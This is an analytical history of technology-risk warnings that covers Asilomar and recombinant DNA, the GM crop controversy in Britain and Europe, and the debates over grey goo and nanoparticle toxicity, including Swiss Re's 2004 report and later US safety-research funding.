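In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that the K-12 strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that added DNA could not turn it into a dangerous germ. NIH revised its guidelines in December 1978, lowering the containment level for most experiments and exempting the safest ones. After that it amended the rules about every three months, and in 1979 it adopted a formal programme of research into the risks. By 1983, Talbot reports, researchers in thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard.

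We can't tell from that record whether the precautions were necessary, because it would look the same whether the danger never existed or containment worked. The rules were at least easy to correct, as Collingridge recommended for new technologies. Public oversight grew while the technical rules shrank. The national committee grew from 14 members, all scientists, to 25, at least six of whom had to know about law, public attitudes, health or the environment. Each institution had to include two outsiders on its safety committee.

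People still cite Asilomar as a model for other fields, including AI, but critics have long objected to its narrow attendance and agenda. Toumey notes that the scientists who wrote its rules were committed to the research, and that public health experts, laboratory workers and environmentalists had no say. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate had dealt almost entirely with accidents and ignored bioterrorism. The meeting also set aside the ethics of altering plants, animals and people.

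Berg replied in a 2004 essay for the Nobel Prize website that those uses were still far off in 1975, while the risk of accidents was the problem that scientists had raised and could address. His reply is weaker on weapons, which governments were already developing with older methods. The narrow agenda probably explains why the scientists agreed so quickly. However, the Cambridge citizens' board limited its agenda in much the same way, calling the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering "beyond the scope of our charge", so involving a wider range of people did not guarantee that more questions would be considered.

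### GM crops and the limits of case-by-case assessment

The 1976 guidelines prohibited researchers from releasing gene-spliced organisms into the environment. By the late 1980s companies wanted to plant gene-spliced crops in fields, and in 1990 European governments agreed on a directive that required a risk assessment for each product. The governments considered the directive precautionary because it came before any products existed and required companies to look for harms that nobody had yet observed.

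For *From Bio to Nano*, Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues interviewed ten people in 2004 who had been involved in British and European GM policy, including regulators, scientists and campaigners. They argue that in practice the British advisory committee on GM releases relied on kinds of harm that science had already proved in earlier products. Ministers then cited the committee's conclusions as "sound science", and there was no official channel for worries that did not fit its method, such as corporate control of food, loss of consumer choice and the sense that the decision had already been made.

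The committee's former chairman, John Beringer, also saw a technical problem with reviewing one application at a time. One field of insect-resistant rapeseed would hardly affect the bird population, so the committee had no reason to refuse it, but if every farm grew such crops, the effect on insects and birds could be enormous. "Where is the mechanism to put it all together?" Beringer asked. Genes from different crops might also combine. Four approved genes can occur together in 11 combinations of two or more, and ten genes in 1,013. Julie Hill, another former member, recalled that the committee had attached such strict conditions to field trials that the trials revealed little about commercial farming.

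Kearnes and colleagues conclude that the big British campaign groups followed public unease about GM crops more than they created it. Scientists and companies often blamed campaigners for the conflict. Nigel Poole, formerly of the agrochemical company Zeneca, said that people "were being fed downright lies". But the big groups were slow to act. Greenpeace protested against a shipload of Monsanto's GM soya in 1996 and then did not know what to do next. Friends of the Earth took up the issue only in 1998. Greenpeace's chief scientist said that the group based its position on scientific risk, so it had also adopted the official way of talking about the problem. Kearnes and colleagues rely partly on their own experience of those years and on later interviews, but the dates of the campaigns support their conclusion.

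### The Pusztai affair and the European halt

In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, said on British television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats and weakened their immune systems. He had not yet published the work. The institute suspended him and did not renew his contract. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reviewed the data in 1999 and found the experiments too flawed to support any conclusion. *The Lancet* published part of the work that October, alongside a critique.

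The Royal Society was probably right about the rats, but the institute's treatment of Pusztai harmed the field's reputation because it looked as if a scientist had lost his job for reporting a danger. The dispute over whether he had done proper science was a form of boundary work, and it drew attention away from his warning's reasonable request for more thorough feeding tests.

European governments approved no new GM crop or food for sale between October 1998 and May 2004, although no law ordered them to stop. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block approvals until the European Union had rules on labelling and on tracing GM ingredients, and other governments asked for more caution. In 2001 a revised directive extended the rules to wider ecological effects. Governments had therefore changed their practice about three years before the written rule changed,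 and the pressure on them came more from voters and shoppers than from new evidence of harm.

### "GM Nation?" and its missing middle

The British government had tried two small public discussions in the mid-1990s, but neither visibly affected policy. In the summer of 2003 it paid for a much larger one, called "GM Nation?". The organisers counted about 675 meetings and nearly 37,000 completed questionnaires. Just over half of respondents did not want GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances, and only 2 per cent would accept them in all circumstances.

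The people who replied had chosen to take part, and people with strong opinions are more likely to attend a meeting about crops. Collecting more replies does not correct this bias. When Poortinga and Pidgeon of the University of East Anglia surveyed 1,363 people that summer, they found 36 per cent opposed to GM food, 13 per cent in favour and 39 per cent neither for nor against. The margin of error for a random sample of that size is about three percentage points, far too small to explain the difference between the survey and the replies.

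The organisers had foreseen this problem and recruited 77 people with no known involvement in the issue for separate discussions. They were less hostile at first, and as they learned more they became more worried about the risks but also more willing to accept some benefits, such as medical ones. "GM Nation?" was therefore a fair guide to how strongly opponents of GM crops felt, which mattered more to a supermarket than how many there were, though it was a poor measure of their number.

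### Insurers, and the cost of saying no

Farm, a campaign group for independent farmers, reported in October 2003 that Britain's main agricultural insurers would not cover growers against GM liabilities. The insurers said that too little was known about long-term effects. They also had a more immediate reason to refuse, which was the risk of claims for lost sales. In 2000 StarLink, a GM maize that US regulators had approved only for animal feed, was found in taco shells. Its makers later agreed to pay farmers $110 million for lost sales, although nobody had proved that it made anyone ill. Pollen that drifts into a neighbour's organic crop could cause the same kind of loss. The official risk assessment covered only harm to health and the environment, but insurers also have to consider whether buyers will refuse a crop.

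In March 2004 the British government approved one GM maize in principle. Large farm trials had found it slightly better for wildlife than ordinary maize grown with its usual weedkillers. Its owner, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions of approval made it uneconomic.

The opponents' success left some people worse off. Klümper and Qaim's 2014 review of 147 studies found that, on average, GM crops had raised yields by 22 per cent and farmers' profits by 68 per cent, and had cut pesticide use by 37 per cent. The gains in yield and profit were larger in developing countries than in rich ones, so European farmers probably gave up less than these averages suggest. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) estimated that the delay of golden rice, which contains a source of vitamin A, had lost India 1.4 million years of healthy life over about a decade. Their figure depends on attributing the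 delay to opponents and regulators, but plant breeders also needed years to make the rice work. In 2016 the US National Academies found no solid evidence that approved GM foods were less safe to eat than other foods, so the main health warning looks mistaken.

### The lesson that officials and scientists drew

Many people in science policy came to believe a simple story in which the public had loved genetic engineering and then turned against it. Rip (2006), in *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists*, studied such stories as "folk theories", meaning general beliefs that grow out of a group's own experience, serve its purposes, and are not systematically tested by anyone in the group. *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, a post about the article on the blog Soft Machines, describes three of them. The first is that every new technology goes from "wow to yuck", with GM as the model case.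 The second is the consulting firm Gartner's "hype cycle", in which inflated hopes collapse before real products arrive. The third is that the public is frightened. Rip thought scientists believed this far more firmly than surveys justified, and he called their condition "nanophobia-phobia".

The history of recombinant DNA does not fit the "wow to yuck" pattern. Cambridge residents packed city hall to oppose it in 1976, during the supposed years of delight. Opinion there later moved the other way. In 1982 nobody came to object when Biogen applied to build a pilot factory, and Vellucci, by then keen on the jobs and taxes, told the head of another firm that he would "roast" him in public but wanted him to come. In the crop dispute, the 39 per cent who were neither for nor against had not swung from one view to the other.

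The people Kearnes and colleagues interviewed disagreed about what had gone wrong. Poole and Raymond Baker, who had run Britain's main funder of biological research, blamed dishonest campaigners and the press. Beringer thought ministers had used his committee to avoid making decisions themselves. Kearnes and colleagues argue that officials had copied their methods from disputes over nuclear power and farm chemicals, and had then mistaken distrust of institutions for ignorance of science.

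The "wow to yuck" story changed behaviour anyway, because part of it was true. European approvals had stopped for more than five years and a government-backed crop had gone unplanted, whatever the public had felt in the 1970s. Research managers could want to avoid the same result without understanding its cause. Safety studies and public meetings cost little compared with a lost market, so they could seem worthwhile even to a manager who thought a backlash unlikely. The story is also hard to disprove, because if officials consult people early and no backlash follows, they can credit the consultation even though the public might never have objected.

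The mistaken part of the story mattered when officials chose a remedy. Officials who thought public fear had killed GM crops would fund reassurance, and perhaps toxicology to support it. If the problem was instead that officials had defined the risks too narrowly, they would also need to let people ask who owns a technology and whether anyone needs it. Nanotechnology officials, who were determined that their field would not become "the next GM", could draw either conclusion.

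## Nanotechnology to 2004: the warning that was accepted and the one that was dismissed

In the early 2000s, some people feared that nanotechnology would lead to molecular machines that copied themselves without limit, though nobody had built one. Others feared nanoparticles, which companies were already putting into sunscreens and paints. The machines attracted far more attention at first, but by the summer of 2004 officials and senior scientists broadly agreed that nanoparticles, but not the machines, needed study.

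### Drexler's machines and the arithmetic of copying

The American engineer Eric Drexler described machines called "assemblers" in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. As Rip and van Amerom recount, he imagined that they would build products atom by atom, with complete precision and no pollution.

An assembler would have to copy itself to be useful, because atoms are so small. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² of them, so a single assembler placing a million atoms a second would take about 1.6 billion years to build one gram. Drexler supposed that an assembler could copy itself in 1,000 seconds and that each copy would then do the same, so the number of machines would double every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, it would have doubled 36 times, to about 68.7 billion. Together, each placing a million atoms a second, these machines could build the gram in just over eight days.

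Drexler calculated that if the copying continued, the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day and more than the Earth in less than two days. The Earth weighs about 6 × 10²¹ tonnes, so reaching that mass from one tonne takes 73 more doublings, or just over 20 hours. Without a built-in way to stop them, the machines would consume the planet and leave only a mass of themselves, known as "grey goo".

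This calculation assumes that the machines never run short of fuel or materials. *E. coli* bacteria can divide every 20 minutes, and on the same assumption a single one would outweigh the Earth in about two days. In reality they soon run out of food. Grey goo was therefore a danger only if somebody could build a machine that could use almost anything as fuel and material, and the arithmetic doesn't show whether that is possible.

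Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for nanotechnology. According to *The Big Down* (2003), a report by the Canadian campaign group ETC Group, the institute advised designers to make such machines depend on a fuel that doesn't exist in nature. Scientists at Asilomar had relied on much the same safeguard when they called for bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory.

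Drexler wanted people to build assemblers, so at this stage he was an insider warning about his own proposal. In the 1990s some chemists took his ideas seriously, including Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering buckyballs, hollow molecules of 60 carbon atoms. Smalley took part in open discussions at Foresight conferences in 1995 and 1997.

### Bill Joy's essay and the money at stake

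Grey goo became a public controversy after Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* in 2000. Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could all produce things that copy themselves, and that researchers should give up the most dangerous work.

The essay appeared just as nanotechnology was becoming a large, publicly funded field. According to the ETC Group, US federal spending rose from $116 million in 1997 to $422 million in 2001, and President Bush requested $710 million for 2003. Researchers now stood to lose from a public scare. In 2002 Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* described a deadly swarm created with nanotechnology. The physicist Wolfgang Heckl told a Canadian newspaper that frightened readers might call their senators, which could affect research funding.

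Heckl's worry fits what Rip called "nanophobia-phobia". When the ETC Group searched the internet in 2004, it found that most mentions of the grey goo threat came from scientists and promoters worried about what the public might think.

Joy also proposed using insurance instead of regulators to control such dangers. In a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy suggests insurance as risk reduction mechanism for nanotechnology*, he suggested that insurers price catastrophe into the cost of doing business, which would make the most dangerous products too expensive to sell. This could work for a drug with a record of side effects, but insurers could not have calculated a meaningful price for grey goo, because there was no record of losses and nobody would be left to pay or collect a claim.

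### The technical dispute between Smalley and Drexler

Smalley turned against assemblers in *Scientific American* in September 2001, raising two objections about the "fingers" that would have to hold the atoms. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to work in a space only a few atoms wide. They would also be too sticky to release the atom they carried, because it would bond to them.

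George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist, objected more broadly that nobody knew how to design a machine of any size that could sustain and copy itself. He thought that imitating even the simplest living cell would be a staggering achievement.

Drexler replied that his designs did not use fingers of the kind Smalley described. He also argued that molecular machines must be able to build things in principle, because those in living cells already build tissue and more molecular machines. The two men argued again in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley answered that a cell's machinery works in water and can make only certain kinds of material, which do not include steel or silicon chips. He said that machines that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that nobody knew. Drexler maintained that machines could work without water by mechanically guiding reactive molecules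 into position.

Drexler's example of living cells disproves any claim that self-copying molecular machinery is impossible. But grey goo would require machines that can do much more than a cell. They would have to break down almost any material, work in almost any surroundings and keep copying at full speed. Neither Drexler nor Smalley showed whether anyone could build such machines. Rip and van Amerom consider the debate somewhat inconclusive, but people in business and government, and many scientists, treated it as a victory for Smalley.

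### How the field shut Drexler out

Congress was writing a nanotechnology funding law at the same time. Brad Sherman, a California congressman who supported Drexler, added a clause to the House version calling for a study of whether "molecular manufacturing" was technically feasible. If it was, the study would also estimate when it might arrive and propose a research agenda. Nanotechnology researchers protested, and industry representatives may have lobbied against the clause.

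The final law, passed in December 2003, called for a study of "molecular self-assembly" instead. Chemists already knew that molecules could join up by themselves under the right conditions, as carbon atoms do when they form buckyballs. The new wording still mentioned manufacturing at the molecular scale, so a determined reviewer could have examined Drexler's proposal. Mark Modzelewski of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an American trade group, doubted that anyone would. He said that the "legitimate scientific community" had no interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions".

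Modzelewski's remark is a plain example of boundary work, because it puts Drexler outside science without addressing the fingers argument. Smalley did something similar when he accused Drexler of "scaring our children". Drexler thought money explained the change. He said scientists had been happy to call their work nanotechnology while the word was fashionable, and were then upset to find it associated with frightening stories. In his view, they no longer needed him once their funding was secure. The dates are consistent with this, since Rip and van Amerom find that the effort to exclude him began in earnest after the US programme won its funding in 2000 and was complete by late 2003.

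In 2004 Drexler and his colleague Chris Phoenix, the people most closely associated with grey goo, dropped the warning. They wrote that molecular factories would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves, and that military misuse was a more immediate threat. Their opponents presented the article as a confession that grey goo had been a fantasy, and journalists repeated this. The article may have been an attempt to rejoin the scientific discussion, but it gave critics another reason to ignore Drexler.

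In July 2004 the ETC Group denied ever having spoken about grey goo and blamed nanotechnology's promoters for spreading the idea. The denial was untrue, as *The Big Down* contains a passage headed "Gray Goo" that quotes Drexler's arithmetic at length. On 11 July Prince Charles also distanced himself from grey goo, writing in the *Independent on Sunday* that he had never believed in it. The *Mail on Sunday* had reported in April 2003 that he was worried about it, and Harry Kroto, who had shared the Nobel Prize with Smalley, had accused him of "a complete disconnection from reality". Rip and van Amerom think that both the group and the prince had used grey goo to draw attention to nanotechnology's risks, but that by 2004 they no longer needed it and could have lost support by continuing to use it.

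Drexler's exclusion did not settle whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The 2003 law allowed for government studies of grey goo, but officials took no steps towards one. Chemists went on building molecular motors, usually without mentioning Drexler, and one of them, Ben Feringa, shared a Nobel Prize for such work in 2016. In 2007 a British research council granted £2.5 million for an attempt to build a machine that could assemble materials molecule by molecule. The machine would use a different method from Drexler's and would not copy itself, so the project had little bearing on grey goo. But the grant shows that a funder could take part of Drexler's vision seriously when someone else proposed it.

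The warning about self-copying machines moved backwards on the five-stage scale. Chemists could discuss it in the 1990s, but by 2004 a scientist who raised it risked ridicule.

### Nanoparticles: the asbestos comparison begins inside the field

The warning about nanoparticles began with scientists who were paid to promote nanotechnology. In March 2002 researchers from a centre at Rice University in Texas, where Smalley also worked, met officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency. The centre had a $10.5 million grant from the National Science Foundation. One of its engineers, Mark Wiesner, said that nanoparticles had built up in the livers of laboratory animals and entered living cells. He asked whether carbon nanotubes would be the best thing since sliced bread "or the next asbestos".

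A carbon nanotube is a hollow thread of carbon that may be only a nanometre wide but thousands of nanometres long. Nanotubes are needle-shaped, like asbestos fibres. Wiesner thought they posed little threat at the time because they clump together, and clumps are less dangerous to the lungs than single fibres. But researchers were looking for ways to separate them, because single fibres are more useful, and this could also make nanotubes more harmful.

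The ETC Group, which had campaigned against genetically modified crops under an earlier name, picked up the story from a trade journal. *No Small Matter!* (2002) repeated Wiesner's remark and called on the heads of state due to meet in Johannesburg that August to stop commercial production of new nanomaterials. The group added little scientific evidence of its own, but it turned the scientists' open questions into a demand that required a response.

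The ETC Group also pointed out a contradiction in how companies and regulators treated these materials. It expected companies to tell patent offices that their particles were new while telling safety regulators that they were not. Titanium dioxide, for example, is white, but its nanoparticles are transparent, which makes them more attractive in a sunscreen. The US Food and Drug Administration had nevertheless decided that the nanoparticles were a grade of an approved ingredient and not a new one.

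Some early evidence was reassuring but not very informative. Polish researchers had put soot containing nanotubes into the windpipes of guinea pigs, found no measurable inflammation four weeks later, and concluded that working with such soot was unlikely to carry any health risk. Asbestos had taken decades to cause visible harm, so a four-week test could not have ruled out a similar delay with nanotubes.

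Drexler's own Foresight Institute mocked the call for a halt, filing its story, *Call for moratorium on commercial nanomaterials*, under the "ban-it-first-ask-questions-later dept." People who warned about one danger of nanotechnology were not necessarily open to warnings about another.

### From denial to the first studies, 2003 to March 2004

*The Big Down*, published in January 2003, repeated the demand for a moratorium. It also discussed grey goo and said that molecular manufacturing should not go ahead, even in the laboratory, until society had assessed it. By combining these concerns with its evidence on nanoparticles, the ETC Group made it easy for critics to dismiss that evidence as science fiction. Promoters of nanotechnology at first denied that there were any risks and said that nobody should listen to the group. According to a news feature in *Nature*, some researchers saw no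 need to join the argument.

Vicki Colvin, who directed the Rice centre, was harder to dismiss. Researchers at her centre had been "stunned" to find no toxicology studies of synthetic nanomaterials in a field with more than 12,000 citations a year. On 9 April 2003 she told the House science committee that the history of genetically modified organisms showed why researchers should study risks early. She asked for more research money, not a halt, so scientists could agree with her without giving up their work.

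The ETC Group expanded its demands five days later, when its *Size Matters!* (2003) announced a report calling for a moratorium that also covered materials made in laboratories. A year later, its press release *Nanotech* (2004) dated the call for a laboratory moratorium to mid-2002, although the group's 2002 text had asked only for a halt to commercial production.

The new report included a six-page review by Vyvyan Howard, a toxicologist at the University of Liverpool, who thought particles became more toxic as they became smaller. Scientists responded more calmly than they had to the group's earlier reports. In Semiconductor Digest's *Survey finds the smaller the size, the bigger the possible risks*, Colvin pointed out that people encounter far less of most engineered nanomaterials than of diesel fumes. An Environmental Protection Agency official agreed with Howard that regulators should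 look again at approved materials when companies sold them as nanoparticles.

The newspaper story about Prince Charles appeared on 27 April. In June the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology's benefits and risks. Rip and van Amerom say the prince's concerns contributed to this decision. If so, the publicity about grey goo helped bring about an inquiry that dismissed grey goo but took the risks of nanoparticles seriously.

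In July, Greenpeace's British branch published a report it had commissioned from the researcher Alexander Arnall. Greenpeace was interested in the technology's possibilities and did not call for a moratorium, though it said one might become necessary if industry did not invest more in studying the risks. Modzelewski still called the report "industrial terrorism", and Sherwood Boehlert, chairman of the House science committee, said there would always be "people on the extreme".

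According to Rip and van Amerom, by the end of 2003 promoters had stopped denying the risks and accepted that someone might study them while development continued. Very little money was available for this. The White House had requested $710 million for nanotechnology in 2003, of which the Environmental Protection Agency was due to receive $5 million. The ETC Group reported that no more than a tenth of the agency's nanotechnology grants would go to research on possible harms. That would have been at most about $500,000, or 0.07 per cent of the total request, though other agencies also funded some relevant work, including the Rice centre.

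In March 2004, the toxicologist Eva Oberdörster told a meeting of the American Chemical Society that buckyballs in water had damaged the brains of young largemouth bass after two days. News outlets around the world reported the result, and other scientists criticised her methods. The study was small, covered only one species, and showed little about how the particles would affect people. But it gave scientists a result to argue about, and nobody had one for self-copying machines.

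The European Commission had already begun to act. Its *Nanotechnologies* (2004) describes a workshop on 1 and 2 March with 17 invited experts. They included Colvin; Howard and Arnall, who had both written for campaign groups; and Annabelle Hett of Swiss Re, who was about to publish her own report. The experts agreed unanimously that nobody could predict a nanoparticle's effects from the toxicity of the same material in bulk. They distinguished free particles, which can enter the body, from particles fixed inside a solid, which are much less worrying. Their twelve recommendations included a standard naming system, a review of existing regulations and the containment of free engineered particles.

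### What Swiss Re argued in May 2004

Swiss Re presented its report at a press conference in London on 10 May 2004. Hett, the main author, was a vet who had studied mad cow disease for the Swiss government.

Her most detailed argument was about inhaling nanoparticles. Mucus in the airways catches most large particles, and the body carries them out. Smaller ones reach the air sacs deep in the lungs, where scavenger cells clear them. If too many arrive, these cells become overloaded and the surrounding tissue becomes inflamed. Some nanoparticles pass into the blood, and others may travel from the nose to the brain along the nerves used for smell. The lungs react much more strongly to small particles than to an equal weight of larger particles of the same substance, even if the larger ones are harmless.

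Surface area may explain this. A thousand spheres 100 nanometres across contain as much material as one sphere 1,000 nanometres across, but have ten times the surface area. Chemical reactions happen at the surface, so the same weight of material can be more effective as a catalyst when the particles are smaller, and perhaps more harmful in a lung. Manufacturers also coated many particles to stop them clumping, which kept them small and mobile.

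Hett was less reliable on protective equipment. She thought that face masks offered little protection because their pores were too large, but a good filter catches the smallest particles well because they move about randomly and tend to hit the fibres and stick. Her criticism of the safety sheets for titanium dioxide nanopowder was sounder, since their advice seemed to have been copied from the sheets for larger particles.

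The comparison with asbestos was more cautious than the headlines suggested. The trade website PropertyCasualty360's *Nanotechnology The Next Asbestos?* (2004) put the question in its title, but Swiss Re did not predict that nanoparticles would cause the same diseases. It noted that nanotubes, the particles most like asbestos fibres, were only a small part of production. The company was mainly comparing the two as possible sources of late claims:

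| Feature | Nanotechnology | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| A single, defined substance | No | Yes |
| Widely used around the world | Yes | Yes |
| Causes immediate poisoning | No | No |
| Stays in the body or environment | In some cases | Yes |
| Long-term effects | Conceivable | Yes |
| Known harm | Unknown | Cancer |
| Could lead to a series of claims | Yes | Yes |

Liability made engineered particles a special concern for an insurer. Someone whose lungs were harmed by soot in city air could hardly say which engine it came from, but an engineered particle might be traceable to the company that made it, and the injured person could then sue that company. Swiss Re wanted more public money for toxicity tests and thought the authorities should take precautions "whatever the difficulties".

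Swiss Re deliberately left grey goo aside. It was surprised that public debate had focused on intelligent, self-copying robots when companies were already selling nanoparticles that had attracted little attention. An insurer has a commercial reason for this choice whether or not Drexler was right, because only products on or near the market can lead to claims on its policies.

### What the academies recommended and rejected

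In a report published at the end of July 2004, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering concluded that most nanotechnology posed no new risks, and that the main concern was free nanoparticles and nanotubes. They recommended that regulators treat a substance in this form as a new chemical, even if they had already approved it in bulk. They also recommended that factories and research laboratories handle the particles as if they were hazardous and release as little as possible into the environment. They called for a scientific committee to assess free nanoparticles before companies used them in products such as cosmetics, and for the government to pay for a research centre to study their effects.

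The academies rejected a moratorium on making nanoparticles and saw no reason to study grey goo. Rip and van Amerom say the academies could now simply treat Drexler's ideas as fiction, which went further than the scientific argument had.

The ETC Group nevertheless welcomed the report as a vindication. In the group's *UK Report* (2004), campaigner Jim Thomas recalled that the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, had said a year earlier that existing regulations were adequate, and added that "he was wrong". The group had lost on its main demand but was right that official opinion had changed. The warning about nanoparticles was now a legitimate topic, with some funded research on it. It had not yet produced a written rule, because the academies could only advise.

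### Did Swiss Re's report tip the balance?

Rip and van Amerom argue that the balance shifted "irreversibly" when Swiss Re's report appeared, and that the report would not have had this effect two years earlier. The best evidence for the first claim is how business behaved. In July 2003 the NanoBusiness Alliance had compared a mild report to terrorism. By October 2004 it had joined a council set up by Rice University to reduce the risks of nanoparticles. Campaigners had not softened their tone in between, but an insurer was harder to dismiss as an enemy of industry and could impose financial costs on companies that ignored it.

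However, official bodies had acted earlier. The British government had commissioned the academies' study eleven months before Swiss Re's press conference, and the European Commission had held its workshop ten weeks before. Oberdörster's fish study was already in the news. Swiss Re can't have caused any of this, and the academies would probably have reached much the same conclusions without it.

The report also drew heavily on earlier warnings. It cites Colvin's work and *The Big Down*, and its appendix reproduces three tables from the Greenpeace report that American promoters had dismissed as propaganda. Four of the quotations in its margins, including one from Plato, had also appeared in *The Big Down*. Swiss Re therefore added its reputation and an analysis of liability to a case that others had already made. Readers who would have ignored a campaign group's leaflet could now find some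 of the same material in an insurer's report.

The claim about timing is hard to test because more than half of the works in Swiss Re's reference list appeared after May 2002, so the company could not have written the same report two years earlier. Munich Re published a report in January 2002, before the Rice scientists had spoken to the Environmental Protection Agency, but it is a poor substitute for an earlier Swiss Re report. It was vaguer, and Rip and van Amerom list it among the documents that described nanotechnology's dangers in terms of grey goo.

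Among the other possible causes, the lack of toxicology research mattered more than its results. The early results were few and open to dispute, but it was difficult to deny Colvin's finding that hardly anyone had looked for toxic effects. Prince Charles probably affected the date of the British inquiry more than its findings. The conflict over GM crops gave people a reason to respond to both Colvin's finding and Prince Charles. Colvin cited that conflict in Congress to warn of a public backlash, and Scientific American's 2003 article *Nanotech* raised the same possibility.

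Secure funding probably made it easier to admit a risk once the other pressures had built up. According to Scientific American, the House approved $2.36 billion over three years for nanotechnology in May 2003, and the law passed that December. A scientist who then called for more toxicology research was unlikely to endanger the whole programme. But funding alone can't explain the change, because the programme had been growing since 2000 and its supporters were still denying the risks in early 2003.

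The same pressures worked against the warning about self-copying machines. Fear of a backlash gave scientists a reason both to study nanoparticles and to silence talk of grey goo. Toxicologists could test nanoparticles on animals, but nobody had a self-copying machine to test. Taking the nanoparticle warning seriously meant new grants and some extra precautions, while Joy had asked researchers to abandon lines of work. These differences all favoured the nanoparticle warning, so we can't infer from its success which warning was better founded.

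## Nanotechnology after 2004: risk research, reporting schemes and insurance

After officials accepted in 2004 that nanoparticles needed study, the United States more than doubled its spending on safety research in five years, but Britain set aside almost no new money. Both governments asked companies to volunteer what they knew about their materials, but few did. Insurers watched closely for several years, then lost interest because the claims they had feared did not come.

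### How much money went to safety research

In March 2010 the reporter Andrew Schneider wrote for AOL News that the US government spent billions on developing nanotechnology and comparatively little on its risks. The office that coordinates the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal research programme, replied that safety spending had risen from $34.8 million in 2005 to $91.6 million in 2010. Bosso (2016), in *Settling into the midstream?*, recounts the exchange and notes that the whole programme cost about $1.7 billion in 2010. Both sides were right, since safety spending had grown quickly but was still only about a twentieth of the total.

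The later figures below come from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget* (2026).

| Year | Safety research (from 2024, "responsible development") | Whole programme | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $34.8 million | about $1,200 million | 2.9% |
| 2010 | $91.6 million | about $1,700 million | 5.4% |
| 2024 | $53.9 million | $2,248.3 million | 2.4% |
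| 2025 (estimate) | $49.1 million | $2,122.4 million | 2.3% |
| 2026 (proposed) | $15.5 million | $1,449.1 million | 1.1% |

"Responsible development" covers more than safety research, so spending on safety research has probably fallen at least as steeply since 2010 as the figures indicate. The 2026 proposal includes no nanotechnology funding for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which studies dangers to workers and spent $10.5 million on nanotechnology in 2024.

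In Britain, the academies asked for a dedicated research centre but did not get one. For the fifth anniversary of their report, the Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark?* (2009) collected the views of 28 people. Anthony Seaton, a doctor who had helped write the report, said the government had provided almost no new money, although a substantial research effort had started anyway. Andrew Maynard, a scientist who had led nanotechnology safety research for the US government, thought funders had held back work on carbon nanotubes by disregarding the academies' advice. He also noted that people were releasing free nanoparticles at 45 sites around the world to clean up soil and groundwater, a practice the academies had wanted governments to prohibit until more was known.

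Seaton partly defended the funders. A medical research funder has to weigh the theoretical risk from nanoparticles against pandemics, brain disease and air pollution, and he thought nanoparticles were a small problem by comparison. He may have been right about the ranking, but a new hazard with no known victims will nearly always lose such a comparison. With a dedicated centre, the research would not have had to compete with those problems for funding.

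Funding was one of several weaknesses. In *Late lessons from early warnings for nanotechnology*, Hansen, Maynard and colleagues (2008) applied the European Environment Agency's lessons from asbestos and other hazards to nanotechnology. They found that risk research lacked a strategy that would lead to clear answers, and that many of the government bodies promoting nanotechnology were also responsible for regulating it.

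### What long nanotubes did in mice

In May 2008 Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and colleagues, mostly at the University of Edinburgh, published a direct test of the comparison between carbon nanotubes and asbestos. They injected 50 micrograms of material into the abdomens of mice, where it would touch the lining in which mesothelioma can start. Some mice received long, fairly straight nanotubes, and others short or tangled ones. Comparison groups received long asbestos fibres, short asbestos fibres or carbon black, a fine, non-fibrous soot.

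In mice examined after a day, long nanotubes had caused inflammation, and in those examined after a week, clumps of immune cells called granulomas had formed on the lining. Long asbestos fibres had much the same effect. The short and tangled nanotubes, the short asbestos and the carbon black caused little or no such reaction, although these nanotubes and the carbon black were made of carbon, like the long nanotubes.

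Length was therefore the likely cause. The body's scavenger cells can't fully enclose a fibre longer than about 15 to 20 micrometres. They keep trying, and release substances that inflame the surrounding tissue.

The experiment lasted only a week, which was too short to show whether nanotubes cause cancer. It also bypassed the lungs, so it could not show whether enough inhaled nanotubes would reach the lining to do harm. In a Japanese study published the same year, Takagi and colleagues found mesothelioma in most of the mice they injected with long nanotubes, but they used a dose 60 times larger and mice bred to be prone to cancer. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed one type of long nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans. It found too little evidence to classify the others.

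Some of the strongest regulatory action concerned a much more familiar material, titanium dioxide, a white colouring that contains some nanoparticles. Murphy, Mullins and colleagues (2021) report in *Draft guidelines regarding the correct implementation of risk transfer in insurance models* that Europe's food safety authority decided in 2021 that it was no longer safe to use in food. Results like these made "nanotechnology" look too broad a category for a safety rule. A manufacturer might avoid much of the danger from nanotubes by making them short or tangled, but a rule based on size alone would treat all nanotubes alike.

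### Two governments ask for data

In July 2006 the International Risk Governance Council, a Geneva foundation that advises on major risks, discussed its plans for nanotechnology at Swiss Re's conference centre. Its white paper separated simple materials, such as the particles in paints and cosmetics, from future devices that would change while in use and might raise deeper social questions. Regulators could assess the simple materials with familiar methods once they had better data. One participant wanted to first discuss whether society should have nanotechnology at all.

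Swiss Re's *The Risk Governance of Nanotechnology* (2006) lists "data collection before regulation" among the conference's main findings and expresses hope that voluntary schemes would supply the data. Mihail Roco, one of the white paper's two authors, was the senior nanotechnology adviser at the US National Science Foundation, a major funder of the field. Collecting data first was still reasonable, since a regulator can't set a sensible limit for a material without knowing who makes it or how it behaves.

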